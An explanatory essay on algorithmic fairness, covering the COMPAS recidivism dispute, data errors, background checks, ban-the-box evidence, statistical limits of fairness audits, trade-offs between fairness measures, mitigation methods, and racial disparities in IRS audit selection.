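Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica measured how many of the people who weren't arrested again had been given a bad score, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with bad scores were arrested again. Researchers have since proved that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both tests when one group has a higher rearrest rate. Neither test can show whether the 51% and 39% rearrest rates reflect differences in conduct or in policing.

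### Faults in the data

Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica also made a mistake with dates. Its criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so only people scored by April 1, 2014, could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica dropped people scored later if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. If 100 people were scored in December 2014 and 20 of them had a new arrest by the end of the records, the file would include only those 20, as if everyone scored that month had reoffended.

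ProPublica's COMPAS file wrongly includes 998 people, all of whom had a new arrest. Removing them lowers the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate barely changes, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The positive predictive values Northpointe relied on are too high for both Black and white defendants, because they depend on how many people in the file had a new arrest.

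Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, list deeper problems that nobody can fix by deleting rows:

- US courts may hold someone before trial to prevent violence or flight, but the main outcome is an arrest for almost any crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the example of a defendant who is unlikely to be violent but very likely to be arrested for possessing drugs.
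- The two-year period often runs on long after the trial is over, although the score was meant to inform a decision about the time before it.
- Someone in jail can't easily be arrested again, so the data say little about how the people whom judges detained would have behaved. Fabris and colleagues add that the file doesn't clearly show who was released before trial.
- The race labels treat Hispanic as a race, and an earlier study of officers' racial labels found them inconsistent for everyone except people labelled Black.

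Past arrests are a poor measure of a person's character. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a law professor and former public defender in New Orleans, who said she could infer from three past arrests only that a Black man had been living in the city, whereas the same record was a very bad sign about a white man. A model that uses the number of past arrests gives both men the same points for them.

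Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as an all-purpose test for new fairness methods. That seems right, especially since many papers also delete the smaller racial groups from the data. The data are better suited to ProPublica's original purpose of checking one tool in one county.

### Errors in commercial background checks

Employers and landlords often buy criminal-history reports from private companies, which collect court and police records and match them to people. Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared such reports with official state records for 101 people. They bought one report on each person from a federally regulated company and another from an unregulated source, such as a people-search website.

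| | Regulated company | Unregulated source |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one charge missing | 90% | 92% |
| People with at least one charge not in the state record | 60% | 50% |
| Official charges missing, of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Charges reported that were not in the state record | 472 | 715 |

The last two rows come from an account of the study in Criminal Legal News. Based on their figures, about 42% of the charges in the regulated reports and 73% of those in the unregulated ones had no counterpart in the state record. The private sources listed no charges for 24 of the 101 people.

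Some false entries occur when software matches a record to someone with the same name in the same state but a different date of birth. This is most likely for people with common surnames, so it probably happens more often in groups where many people share a few surnames. Other reports list a charge without its outcome, so a dropped case looks like an open one. The sample of 101 people is small, and state records also contain mistakes, but chance in choosing the sample is unlikely to explain errors this common.

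The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates background-check reports. Companies must follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. They generally can't report an arrest that is more than seven years old and didn't lead to a conviction, unless the job pays $75,000 or more a year, but they can report convictions with no time limit. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to get a report, and must show it to the applicant before turning them down because of it. Many people-search companies say the act doesn't apply to them because they don't sell reports for hiring, although employers are still able to search their websites.

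### Why sealed records survive in copies

Courts in every US state can seal or erase at least some records, which usually means the public can no longer see them. In 2018 Pennsylvania became the first state to seal some records automatically, and about a dozen others have since passed similar laws. New York's law, which took effect in November 2024, covers most convictions once a person has gone without a new conviction for three years after a misdemeanour sentence or eight years after a felony sentence. The courts have until November 2027 to find and seal the old records.

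These laws mainly control what public agencies do. If a company downloads a county's cases in 2016 and a judge seals one of them in 2020, the clerk removes the case from the county's website, but it stays in the company's copy. The clerk has no list of everyone who downloaded the case, and can't publish a list of sealed cases without revealing what the judge wanted hidden. Anyone with an old copy of the county's data can find the sealed cases by checking which ones have disappeared from the website.

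A careful company can download the records again every month and delete its copies of any that have been removed. Researchers rarely do this, because they want a fixed file so that others can repeat their work. ProPublica's file, which includes defendants' names and dates of birth, is still on a public website, and researchers around the world have copies. If a Florida court sealed one of those cases, most people with a copy would never know.

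Researchers testing prediction methods don't need the names, so removing them from the public file would do little harm to that research, although someone could still identify people by looking up their arrest dates and charges in the county's records. Emailing everyone who downloaded the old version, as Sony did with its face dataset, would work better, but the publisher would need to have kept a list of those people from the start.

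### What happened when employers couldn't ask

Many US job application forms used to have a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove it. Employers can still check records later, in New Jersey after a first interview and in New York City after a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men in particular, since about 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other Americans, according to a 2011 estimate.

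Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's ban-the-box law took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name. They also varied at random whether the applicant had a felony conviction, a year without work, or a high school diploma rather than an equivalent certificate.

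Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the law didn't change their forms. Agan and Starr used these employers as a comparison group. They measured how much the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to remove the question, and subtracted the change at companies that had never asked it. For example, if the gap grew by 3 percentage points in the first group and shrank by 1 point in the second, they would attribute a 4-point increase to the law.

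Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one, so the question hurt people with convictions. But at those companies, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law banned the question, and 43% more afterwards. An earlier draft, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), reports that this gap grew by about 4 percentage points, when roughly one application in ten got a callback. It found some evidence that Black applicants without a conviction lost callbacks and that white applicants with one gained them.

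Agan and Starr argue that employers who couldn't see a criminal record guessed from race whether applicants had one, and overestimated how much conviction rates differ between Black and white men. Such guessing is illegal in the United States even when it is accurate on average, but it is hard to prove against any one employer.

The experiment measured callbacks rather than jobs, so it can't show how many people the laws kept out of work. Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied employment itself in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*. Because places adopted these laws at different times, Doleac and Hansen could use a large national household survey to compare changes in employment where a law had just begun with changes elsewhere. Young Black men without a college degree became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of about 5%. This method is weaker than an experiment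 because places that adopt such laws may differ from others in ways that also affect employment.

Later work has made the effect on employment less certain. Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the list of laws that Doleac and Hansen had used. Doleac and Hansen's result held up in the same survey, but Burton and Wasser found no significant effect in a much larger census survey. Evan Rose found that a Seattle law did little for the employment of people with records. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger, whose work the Washington Examiner summarised in *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, concluded that the laws help low-skilled Black workers and probably harm women, who are less likely to have convictions.

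The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, responded that the real problem is racism among employers, and that governments should enforce anti-discrimination laws. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't contradict the evidence of what employers did. The evidence that hiding records increased racial discrimination in callbacks is strong, at least for the two places and the kinds of job Agan and Starr tested. Whether it also reduced Black men's employment across the country is still unresolved.

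### Article 10 of the GDPR

EU law treats criminal records separately from special category data, such as health data. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, organisations may use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority, or when EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. Only an official authority may control a complete register of convictions. Explicit consent is usually enough for an organisation to use health data, but consent allows the use of criminal records only if a law says so. The rules for employers and researchers therefore vary by country.

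The CJEU ruled in 2019 that Article 10 of the GDPR covers information about an investigation or trial even if the person turns out not to have committed the offence. So a charge that ended in acquittal counts, and an arrest probably does too. In 2021 the court ruled against a Latvian law that let anyone find out how many penalty points a driver had for traffic offences, because telling the whole public wasn't necessary for road safety.

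A European county that put its criminal records online for anyone to download, as Broward County did, would probably break the GDPR. The GDPR also covers organisations based in the EU when they use data about people elsewhere, so a university in Paris or Berlin that downloads the COMPAS file needs a legal basis under Article 10 for the records of defendants in Florida.

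## How uneven group sizes and base rates lead to unequal errors

An overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 95% of the people a system scores belong to group A and 5% to group B, and the system is wrong about 4% of A and 24% of B. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%, only one percentage point higher than A's.

The average also affects what developers work on. Cutting A's error rate from 4% to 3% lowers the average by 0.95 points. To get the same improvement from B, they would have to cut its rate from 24% to 5%. A team that targets only the average will spend its time on A.

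### What a small test group can reveal

Suppose an auditor tests the system on 1,000 people chosen at random, 950 from A and 50 from B, and measures error rates of 4% and 24%. Another 1,000 people would give slightly different figures. The usual estimate of how far a measured rate may be from the true one is:

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

Here r is the measured error rate and n is the number of people in the group. The 1.96 makes this a 95% range, so if auditors repeated the test many times, about 95% of their ranges would include the true rate. For B, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50), or about 12 points. For A, it is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 950), or about 1.2 points. So A's true rate is probably between 3% and 5%, and B's between 12% and 36%. The system clearly does worse on B, but the auditor can't tell whether the gap is nearer 10 points or 30.

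Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A 2-point margin for group B requires about 1,750 of its members, and a random sample would need about 35,000 people to include that many. An auditor who knows who belongs to B can sample them directly instead.

The range for a false negative rate is wider still. If 10 of the 50 have the outcome and the system misses four, the rate is 40%, plus or minus 30 points. The formula is also unreliable with numbers this small. If the system misses none of the ten, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a system that misses a quarter of such people would catch all ten about 6% of the time. A popular alternative, the bootstrap, redraws the test set from its own members many times to see how much the rate varies. It also gives a margin of zero here, since every redraw has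 no misses. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap ranges are unreliable for extremely small groups.

Auditors can easily mistake a gap they couldn't detect for no gap. Some software, such as the toolbox in *meval* (2025), lets the user set a minimum size below which it ignores a group. This keeps noise out of a chart, but readers should know which groups were left out. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group "unresolved" instead of treating it as fairly served, and reporting its size, its range and the smallest gap the test could have found. If someone suspects harm to a group too small to test, the paper suggests looking at how the decision procedure works. For example, people could see without a large sample that the race adjustment in the old kidney formula would delay Black patients' transplants.

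Audit verdicts near a pass mark can also change easily. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) audited the same models on the same people while varying the arithmetic and other computing settings. In one test, a language model classified people as employed or not, and the allowed gap between men and women was 5 points. At full precision the model failed, with gaps of 5.7 and 5.2 points on two measures. At a lower precision of the kind companies use to save money, it passed, with gaps of 4.2 and 3.9. Whenever a verdict changed at a threshold the researchers had fixed in advance, the range of uncertainty had already included the pass mark, so an audit that reports only "pass" leaves out that uncertainty.

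### Too few examples

Unequal errors have several causes, and misidentifying the cause leads to the wrong remedy. A group may have too few examples in the training data, a different base rate (the share of its members who have the outcome), or less accurately recorded outcomes (label bias).

A group can have too few training rows or too small a share of them. If group B has only 50 rows, whatever the model learns about B depends heavily on which 50 people they are. Collecting more rows fixes this. A small share is a problem because training reduces the total error over all rows. If a symptom is harmless in group A and dangerous in B, and the model can't tell the groups apart, treating the symptom as harmless gives the lowest total error when B's share is small. Doubling the whole dataset doesn't change that. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) shows mathematically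 that unequal group sizes and unequal base rates can each make a model miss more people in one group, even with very large samples.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap in errors between two groups into three parts:

- Variance is error that arises because a model trained on a different sample would have made different predictions. More rows reduce it.
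- Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit both groups. A more flexible model reduces it.
- Noise is error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded attributes don't settle the outcome. Only recording further attributes reduces it.

If noise differs between groups, a model can't equalise their errors without either new attributes or worse predictions for someone. The researchers therefore recommend collecting better data before constraining the model.

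One study trained a model on Adult, a dataset of census records, to predict who earned over $50,000. The model missed about 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. The gap between these false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 rows to 10,000. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was much wider among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Finer job categories might narrow that gap where more rows of the same kind might not.

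Small groups don't always get the least accurate predictions. When the same study predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the total, compared with 71% for White patients.

### What extra examples from a small group buy

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with a formula that separates the group's own rows from everyone else's:

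error ≈ a ÷ (rows from the group)^p + b ÷ (all rows)^q + c

The researchers estimate a, b, c, p and q from experiments. The first part shrinks only when the dataset has more rows from the group itself. The second shrinks when rows from any group are added, because groups share some patterns. c stays the same however many rows are added.

The formula implies that matching each group's share of the population isn't the best way to fill a dataset, even if the only goal is to minimize average error. Suppose A and B are equally hard to predict and p is 1, so doubling a group's rows halves the first part of its error. The best shares are then proportional to the square roots of the groups' shares of the population. If A is 95% of the population and B is 5%, B should get about 19% of the rows.

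With 10,000 rows, B would have about 1,870 instead of 500. The first part of B's error would fall by 73%, A's would rise by 17%, and the average over the whole population would fall by 28%. The average falls because the 9,500th example from A reduces A's error very little. If p is 0.5, which is closer to what Rolf and colleagues measured on one set of photographs, B's best share is about 12%.

In the experiments, the mix of groups in the training data affected overall performance most at the extremes. On photographs of skin lesions, overall performance dropped sharply when less than a fifth of the training images came from patients aged 55 or over. Between the extremes, overall error hardly changed, but error within each group could change considerably, so developers can often reduce a group's error without raising the average much.

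Picking an exact share is harder. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix of two genres for larger collections. On average, the chosen mix gave the worse-off genre a lower error than equal shares did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in the largest collection ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

Later work found that, for some groups, their share of the training data doesn't affect how well a model does on them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained pretrained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model reading chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not the extra training included any. A model classifying skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the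 extra training included none of them. Neither a group's size in the original data nor how badly the model had done on it before predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

The difference in how the model represented the groups did predict it. If the model turns images from two groups with the same diagnosis into similar lists of numbers, it can learn nearly everything it needs for one group from examples of the other.

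Alloula and colleagues showed this with a model trained to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Leaving red digits out of the training data did not hurt its performance, because the model had learned to ignore colour. Leaving out digits below five, however, hurt it a lot, because a model trained only on higher digits has no information about whether 2 is even. For two large X-ray models, balancing the training data by sex or race changed little, while balancing by the angle or type of image raised accuracy by two or three points.

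The effects were mostly modest. The groups were also coarse, and Alloula and colleagues warn that a model unaffected by the mix of white and non-white patients might still be affected by the mix of finer groups. Their method also requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

### Different base rates

When an imperfect system predicts an outcome that is more common in one group, a conflict arises that more data can't remove. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows this with an easily derived identity that uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true.

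1. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome. The system correctly flags pN × (1 − false negative rate) of them.
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. So for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones.
3. Every wrong flag falls on one of the (1 − p)N people without the outcome. Dividing the number of wrong flags by (1 − p)N gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

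false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a system has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
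| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 350 of 500, or 70% | 140 of 200, or 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the system finds the same share of people with the outcome in each. Yet someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be falsely flagged in the first group. Developers can change which measure is unequal, but they can't remove the inequality. If they lower the first group's false positive rate to 7.5% and keep the PPV at 70%, the system misses 82.5% of the people in that group who have the outcome. If they set both error rates to 30% in both groups, flags are correct 70% of the time in the first group but only 37% of the time in the second. The COMPAS dispute arose from this conflict between measures.

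A similar result holds for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. The average score should be the same in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it.

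Call those two averages x and y. The average score in a group is then px + (1 − p)y, and calibration makes it equal to p. Rearranging gives y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x). With a base rate of 0.5, y has to equal 1 − x, and with 0.2, it has to equal a quarter of 1 − x. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means every prediction is perfect. If predictions are imperfect, the base rates have to be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

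Statistical parity, the requirement that a system flag the same share of each group, also conflicts with equal error rates. With both error rates at 30%, the system in the example flags 50% of the first group and 38% of the second. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) finds that when base rates differ, only random selection gives both. Hiding the groups from the model does not resolve the conflict. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), if base rates differ, removing all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could predict the outcome.

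Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and the choice should depend on what a flag does to people. When a flag brings extra medical care, the people most harmed are those it misses, so false negative rates deserve priority. When a flag can keep someone in jail, false positives matter more. Chouldechova shows that if high scores bring harsher penalties and false positive rates differ between groups, people who would not have reoffended get a harsher average penalty in one group than in the other.

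The impossibility results apply when base rates differ and a flag means the same thing in each group, but even then a careless developer can produce a much larger gap in error rates than the identity requires. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal society.

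### Wrong labels

The accuracy of a base rate depends on how accurately the outcome was recorded. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group B needed urgent care, but staff recorded the need for only 150. The recorded base rate would be 15%, while the true rate would be 20%. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would miss 50 of the 200 patients, a false negative rate of 25%, but an auditor who tested it against the same records would calculate a false negative rate of 0%.

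More records from the same hospital would reinforce the model's mistake, and a larger test set would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Using medical costs as a proxy for need, or arrests as a proxy for crime, can cause the same problem.

### The 2025 experiments

Researchers and lawmakers often treat under-representation as the main cause of unequal errors, and more data from small groups as the main cure. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested that view directly. They took five tables and two collections of medical images, and damaged the training data in two ways:

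- They removed 20%, 80% or 100% of the rows for the disadvantaged group, to imitate under-representation.
- They took people in that group who had the outcome and relabelled 20%, 80% or 100% of them as not having it, to imitate label bias.

The test data stayed the same, so a model trained without any women still had to make predictions about women. The table shows the gap in true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identified) between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, averaged over ten runs.

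| Gap in points | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% relabelled | 100% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women (Adult) | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, married and unmarried (Adult) | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No new arrest, white and Black (COMPAS) | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low violent crime, white and other communities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment, white and other (Folktables) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
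| Good credit, over 25 and younger (German Credit) | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumour, lighter and darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the whole group clearly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons and narrowed it in one. Removing 80% of the group had little effect in any of them. Relabelling all the positive cases widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight, and in four of those, relabelling 20% was enough to do so.

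In the two exceptions, COMPAS and Folktables, a model has trouble predicting a person's race from the other columns. If a model can't identify a group's members, it can't learn a wrong rule for that group alone, so the bad labels make its predictions worse for everyone. In the Adult data, where a model can predict sex from the other columns very well, nearly all the damage fell on women. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found the same pattern in software that outlines objects in images. Labels can therefore be bad even when the gap between groups is small.

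Ceccon and colleagues also compared leaving the group out with including it when 20% of its positive labels were wrong. Leaving the group out gave the smaller gap in six of eight comparisons. They conclude that adding a disadvantaged group to training data without checking its labels can harm its members more than it helps them. That is plausible, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

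The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that under-representation is always the main problem, but weaker evidence about any particular system. The test labels were "unbiased" only in the sense that the researchers hadn't altered them, so the COMPAS figures still measure arrests. Each experiment compared two groups, and most used tabular data, in which the relationship between, say, education and income is probably similar for both groups. Face recognition is different because training a model on other groups' faces does little to help it tell members of one group apart.

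Rolf and colleagues' results conflict with these findings less than they seem to, because both fit Alloula and colleagues' explanation that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents its members differently from other people. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, well-labelled data from small groups for testing first, because testing on fewer people always widens the margin of error.

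### Remedies, and the labels they need

A developer can collect more data overall without group labels, but collecting more specifically from group B requires knowing who belongs to it.

Reweighting makes some rows count more in training without changing the data. If B has 5% of the rows and the developer wants it to count for half, each B row, and any mistake in it, counts ten times as much as it would unweighted. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helped most when a group was very small, but less than a better mix of data would have. On two of their tables it had little effect, and on the book reviews it made predictions worse.

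Another version, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes, also uses the outcome. It gives each row this weight:

weight = (share of rows in the group × share of rows with the outcome) ÷ share of rows with both

Suppose a company hired 40 of 80 men and 5 of 20 women, so it hired 45% of all applicants. A hired woman's row gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8, and a hired man's gets 0.8 × 0.45 ÷ 0.4 = 0.9. After weighting, the hiring rate in the data is 45% for both men and women. Reweighting makes sense if the company's past decisions were biased. It makes much less sense for a disease that is actually more common in one group, because it trains the model on a false base rate.

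*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. It finds that reweighting may work when both groups should get positive predictions equally often and the data favour one over the other. Otherwise it does the most harm to small groups with high base rates, and this harm does not show up in overall accuracy or measures of parity. Equalised data can also look fairer than they are. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study that equalised base rates in hiring data and seemed to achieve parity, until a comparison with audit-study data showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

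A developer can also optimise for the worst-off group. The best-known method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), measures each group's average error throughout training and concentrates on the group with the highest. It needs a group label for every training row. Two other methods need labels only for a smaller set of rows held back from training. One is to train a model twice, giving more weight the second time to the rows it got wrong the first time. The other is to retrain only the model's last layer on data balanced by group.

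*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) compares these methods with its own, which adjusts a trained model without any group labels, on two standard tasks. In the first, the model classifies birds as water birds or land birds, and the hard cases are water birds pictured on land and land birds pictured on water. In the second, it classifies celebrities' hair colour, and the hard cases are blond men. The table shows accuracy for the group where it is lowest.

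| Method | Group labels needed | Birds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Adjusting the finished model | None | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Training twice | Held-back rows | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | Held-back rows | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and held-back rows | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The first two bird results come from a smaller model than the others, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, labels on a modest set of rows seem to produce most of the improvement here. So a hospital that deleted its race column could use a separate survey of consenting patients to improve its model as well as to check it.

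These tasks exaggerate the methods' benefits, though, because each contains a misleading shortcut that the model has to unlearn. The gains on real medical data are much smaller. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran group DRO on images of skin lesions, chests and eyes, with groups defined by sex, age or race. It raised the worst group's AUC in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three, always by less than one point. In Simson and colleagues' broader comparison of fairness methods, gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy.

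Some methods narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for everyone, which researchers call levelling down. In Tan and colleagues' skin images, one method cut the AUC gap between men and women from 2.8 points to 0.8, but the AUC for the worse-served sex was 81.8, down from 82.8 under ordinary training. Reports should therefore give each group's error rates as well as the difference between them.

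Tan and colleagues propose training a specialised model for each group and using it only where it beats the ordinary model on held-back data. In their tests, the worst-served group never did worse than it did with ordinary training. On skin-lesion data split into older and younger patients, the method raised the worse-served group's AUC from 75.1 to 76.0. But the software needs each new patient's group to choose a model, so a hospital using this method would have to keep that attribute in its data.

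## The arguments for and against recording sensitive attributes

Some remedies for unequal errors use a patient's group only during testing, and others use it every time the software runs. Both require someone to record the group, and many people object to that whatever the purpose. Each side makes several separate claims, and there is evidence about most of them.

### The case for recording

People who want organisations to record attributes such as race usually argue in three steps:

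1. Unequal treatment shows only when someone compares groups.
2. Withholding the attribute from a system doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because proxies for it remain in the other data.
3. So someone must hold the attribute.

The claim about comparing groups is right for most decisions that software or large organisations make. In the California triage study, the gap in undertriage between Black and White patients was less than one visit in a hundred, too small to notice by watching the waiting room. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, when an organisation can't compare groups, it often releases a system, someone publicises an outrageous failure, and the organisation patches that one fault. Google, for example, removed the label "gorilla" from its photo software after the software applied it to pictures of Black people. Publicity of this kind doesn't reveal small, steady gaps.

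Some discrimination can be detected without recording any real person's race. Anyone can read an openly unequal rule, such as the old race adjustment for kidney function, without seeing patient records. Researchers can send employers matched applications from invented people, as Agan and Starr did. A hospital could give its nurses written cases that differ only in the patient's race, though nurses who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual.

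Unawareness means withholding the sensitive attribute. Andrus and Villeneuve write that most anti-discrimination rules treat this as fair, but that the results have often been just as discriminatory. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs is one example, though a defender of unawareness could blame that result on a single badly chosen prediction target. The US tax agency is a tougher test of unawareness because it doesn't record race at all.

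### Tax audits by an agency that doesn't record race

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 780,000 of them, or 0.53%. Many of those audits concerned the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to working people on low and middle incomes, which about 19% of taxpayers claimed that year. Software chose about three quarters of the audited EITC returns, with no human review. The government has said that it does not consider race or where a taxpayer lives.

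The researchers measured the racial gap in three steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, with an extended version of the method that US lending regulators used.
2. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One was to weight each taxpayer by that probability. The other was to draw the straight line that best shows how the audit rate rises with the probability.
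3. They checked which way each method errs, using about 2.5 million taxpayers whom Treasury economists had matched to North Carolina's voter records, where people state their own race.

An invented example with two areas shows why they needed both methods.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 800 | 200 |
| Audits of Black taxpayers | 24 (3%) | 4 (2%) |
| Other taxpayers | 200 | 800 |
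| Audits of other taxpayers | 2 (1%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| All audits | 26 (2.6%) | 8 (0.8%) |

The agency audited 28 of the 1,000 Black taxpayers and 6 of the 1,000 others, so the true gap in audit rates is 2.2 percentage points. A researcher who knows only each area's racial mix and total number of audits has to estimate the gap. Weighting by racial mix gives about 1.1 points. Fitting a line to the areas' audit rates gives 3 points, because the rate rises by 1.8 points as the Black share rises from 20% to 80%, and would rise by 3 points from 0% to 100% if the trend held.

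Weighting underestimates the gap because it divides each area's audits in proportion to the number of taxpayers of each race, although the agency audited Black taxpayers more often than their neighbours. The line overestimates the gap because it attributes the whole difference between the areas to race, although the agency also audited people of the same race more often in area 1. When both patterns hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Both held in the North Carolina data, for taxpayers in general and for EITC claimants.

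The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. So the IRS audited Black taxpayers between 2.9 and 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The researchers found similar gaps for four other years between 2010 and 2018.

This is partly because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers. But even among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others.

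Elzayn and colleagues also asked whether Black claimants simply underreported more tax. They couldn't tell from ordinary audits, which cover only the returns the IRS chose, so they used 71,878 audits of returns that the IRS had picked at random for research. Black claimants did tend to underreport larger amounts, but at every level of underreporting they were audited more often than other claimants.

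The researchers then simulated giving the software different goals while keeping the share of EITC claimants audited the same. The figures below use the weighting method.

| How the IRS picks claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The actual audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulated, by predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulated, by predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
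| Simulated, by true underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Software built to find overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the real pattern, while software built to find any unpaid tax reverses it. The usual way people overclaim credits is by listing a child who doesn't qualify. By the weighted estimates, 26.6% of Black claimants' returns had this error, compared with 16.3% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason for the gap is that Black Americans marry less often, and a person can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from people who hide business income, and relatively few of them are Black.

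The agency had a practical reason to focus on credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost it an average of $369.70, compared with $23.09 for any other EITC return. Switching goals would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold, but it would also detect more underreported tax, averaging about $10,200 per selected return instead of about $6,000.

The IRS keeps its real selection method confidential, so the simulation is an approximation, though a close one. It supports the claim that withholding race doesn't prevent unequal treatment. Choosing to look for one kind of mistake was enough to produce unequal treatment without the system inferring anyone's race, so removing every column that correlates with race would probably not have solved the problem.

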